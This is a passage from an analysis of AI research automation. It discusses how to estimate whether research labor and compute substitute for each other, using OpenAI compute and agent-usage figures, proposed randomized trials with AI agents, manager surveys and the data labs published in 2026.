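|---|---|---|---|
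| 1.01 | 0.25% | 0.50% | 0.99% |
| 2 | 12% | 25% | 50% |
| 10 | 16% | 45% | 90% |
| 100 | 8% | 50% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 50% | 99.9% |

The share grows about 50-fold in every column between the first two rows, although A only doubles, so growth from a tiny base is almost no evidence about σ. OpenAI's base must have been small, because a share that grew 100-fold can't have started above 1 percent. The columns differ clearly only after AI does most of the thinking. If A keeps rising and the share of chips running AI researchers peaks and then falls, σ is probably below 1.

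Growth in the stock of chips is another confounder. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. In the model with people, doubling the chips while A stays at 1 raises the best share of chips to give AI researchers from zero to 25 percent at every σ, because human labor is scarcer relative to chips. AI systems may also have learned to do new kinds of tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats this as a shift in weight from people to inference compute, which can raise the share while σ stays constant.

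The figures from July also don't show how much labor the additional chips supplied. OpenAI reported that AI agents' internal token use had grown about 22-fold, much less than the 100-fold growth in the compute share. The two figures may cover different staff, since the company mentions sales and finance as well as research. If they cover the same work and total research compute did not shrink, each token used at least 4.5 times as much compute as before. OpenAI cautions that these figures do not measure research progress.

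A rough calculation suggests that coding inference is still a small share of research compute. By mid-August the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices customers pay, and the 90th-percentile researcher more than $7,000. If the average was $3,000 and 2,000 researchers worked 250 days a year (the average and the headcount are guesses), the total would be $1.5 billion a year. If half of OpenAI's $50 billion compute budget for 2026 goes to research, as in 2025, that is around 6 percent of research compute. At that level, the share could keep rising for some time whether σ is high or low.

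### Why doubling an input reveals so little

A laboratory could instead vary its inputs deliberately, and large changes would distinguish between values of σ better than small ones. With equal weights on labor and compute, doubling labor while holding compute fixed multiplies output by 1.33, 1.41 or 1.46 when σ is 0.5, 1 or 2. Increasing labor a hundredfold multiplies output by about 2, 10 or 30.

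Doubling labor produces differences so small that detecting them would take an impractically large trial. If the output of otherwise similar teams varies by roughly half for unrelated reasons, a laboratory would need about 1,100 teams with normal staffing and another 1,100 with double staffing to distinguish σ = 0.5 from σ = 1 at the usual statistical standards. With a hundredfold difference in labor, a few teams of each kind would be enough.

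A single large increase in labor can still mislead if the weight on compute, α, is unknown. A hundredfold increase raises output 3.2-fold when σ is 1 and α is 0.75, and 3.9-fold when σ is 0.5 and α is 0.25. A tenfold increase separates the two cases better, raising output 1.8-fold in the first and 3.1-fold in the second. Going from ten times to a hundred times as much labor adds 78 percent to output in the first case but only 26 percent in the second. A useful trial therefore needs to test several widely spaced amounts of labor.

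### Randomized budgets, AI labor and surveys

Cunningham and colleagues propose giving teams random amounts of labor and experimental compute, but they acknowledge this would be expensive. Random assignment would solve a problem in Whitfill and Wu's data, where a laboratory may have bought more compute for the same reasons it raised pay. However, teams in the same laboratory share discoveries, and if teams with few chips borrow methods that better-equipped teams developed, compute will look less necessary than it is.

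A cheaper version of the trial would replace human labor with AI labor. A laboratory can give an AI agent a hundred times as many tokens more easily than it can give a team a hundred times as many researchers. For example, the laboratory could combine three token budgets (1, 10 and 100 units) with two chip budgets (1 and 10 units) and test each of the six combinations on many research problems.

Testing agents with the larger chip budget would help explain why they stop making progress. In METR's tests on NanoGPT, the small training program, agents' returns flattened after a few thousand dollars. If an agent with 100 units of thinking improves much more with ten times as many chips, a shortage of experiments was holding it back. If it stays stuck, it has probably run out of ideas, and the plateau is not evidence of a low σ. Agents working on small problems may behave differently from a laboratory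 developing a frontier model.

The easiest test Cunningham and colleagues propose is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. If the speedup from doubling researchers multiplied by the speedup from doubling compute is smaller than the speedup from doubling both, σ is below 1, and if it is larger, σ is above 1. This works even if doubling both inputs less than doubles progress.

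This approach requires very precise answers from managers, though. If doubling both inputs would double progress, an expected speedup of one third from doubling either input alone implies a σ of 0.5, while an expected speedup of 40 percent implies about 0.86. Few managers could justify choosing one of those estimates over the other. Asking about a hundredfold increase in labor would separate high and low values of σ more clearly, but managers have no experience with that much labor.

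Ho and Whitfill propose randomly varying researchers' compute budgets and measuring how much they innovate. They also suggest testing whether algorithms developed in small training runs work in large ones, which would help settle whether only near-frontier experiments contribute to progress. They warn that testing this at the frontier requires a training run of that size, which few organizations can afford.

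### Detecting a change over time

A single trial would estimate σ but couldn't show whether it was changing. The laboratory would have to repeat the trial, perhaps every six months, with the same measure of output and several amounts of labor each time. The next table shows why one amount of labor is not enough. In the first trial, σ is 0.5. By the later trial, either each unit of compute is as productive as three were before, or σ has risen to 0.8. The amount of compute and the weights stay the same, and the higher σ does not raise output at the original mix of inputs.

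| Labor | First trial | Later trial, compute goes three times as far | Later trial, σ has risen to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 5.8 | 5.3 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 10.9 |

A laboratory that tested only 100 units of labor would see output nearly triple in both cases, so it could not tell whether more labor would help. Output has almost reached its ceiling in one case but can still double in the other. Results at 1 and 10 units would distinguish the two cases.

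Each trial must also last long enough for teams to change how they work, or it will measure only the short-run σ. Teams should know that their new budgets will last, because a team that expects its old budget back next month has little reason to redesign its research. In trials with AI agents, the laboratory could let some agents use any method and restrict others to the methods available at the first trial. If the unrestricted agents' advantage grows as both groups get more labor, the new methods are making labor more useful. The laboratory would still need to test several amounts of both labor and compute to tell whether the cause was a higher σ or experiments that need less compute.

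OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack in July 2026 came close to a natural experiment. On July 20, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training, and compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while the researchers remained. OpenAI could in principle compare what teams achieved before, during and after the shortage. But teams spent much of that time adapting to new security rules, and the shortage was too short to show how they would work under a lasting one.

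After OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model on August 7, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent in a week in the reinforcement-learning workloads OpenAI analyzed. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the loss. OpenAI describes this as consistent with researchers substituting other models for Astra. It shows how easily compute can move between projects, which is different from how easily labor can replace compute.

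### What laboratories published in 2026

The 2026 data are mostly about labor. In its September post, OpenAI reported that its research organization used 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every human workday, and that total agent time had been below human time before June. Agent hours and human hours are not equivalent. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

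Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Anthropic also divided its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each one, but published only the overall shares. The individual ratings would help show whether AI is taking over the tasks that reduce the need for experiments, such as choosing and designing experiments, or is mainly writing code.

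The most important missing figure is the level of OpenAI's coding-inference share, since the company published only the share's growth. Cunningham and colleagues write "No data available" beside the inference share of research spending. They also ask laboratories for experimental compute by field and over time, and for total research spending and an index of input prices. In a note on their work, METR says laboratories released a lot of useful data in 2026 but could release much more.

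Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, think companies could relatively easily track researcher headcount, the distribution of compute and capital's share of research spending. They suggest that governments collect the last two confidentially and perhaps publish them only as industry totals. Totals would protect trade secrets but could hide the differences between laboratories that an economist would need to estimate σ.

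Capital's share would also be misleading unless companies separated the chips that run AI researchers from those that run experiments. Anyone tracking the elasticity would therefore need to combine the measures Chan and colleagues propose with the size of experiments, the efficiency of AI researchers on a fixed set of tasks, and the compute used for each accepted improvement. OpenAI already counts experiments and tracks how it allocates chips among models, so it probably has much of the necessary data.
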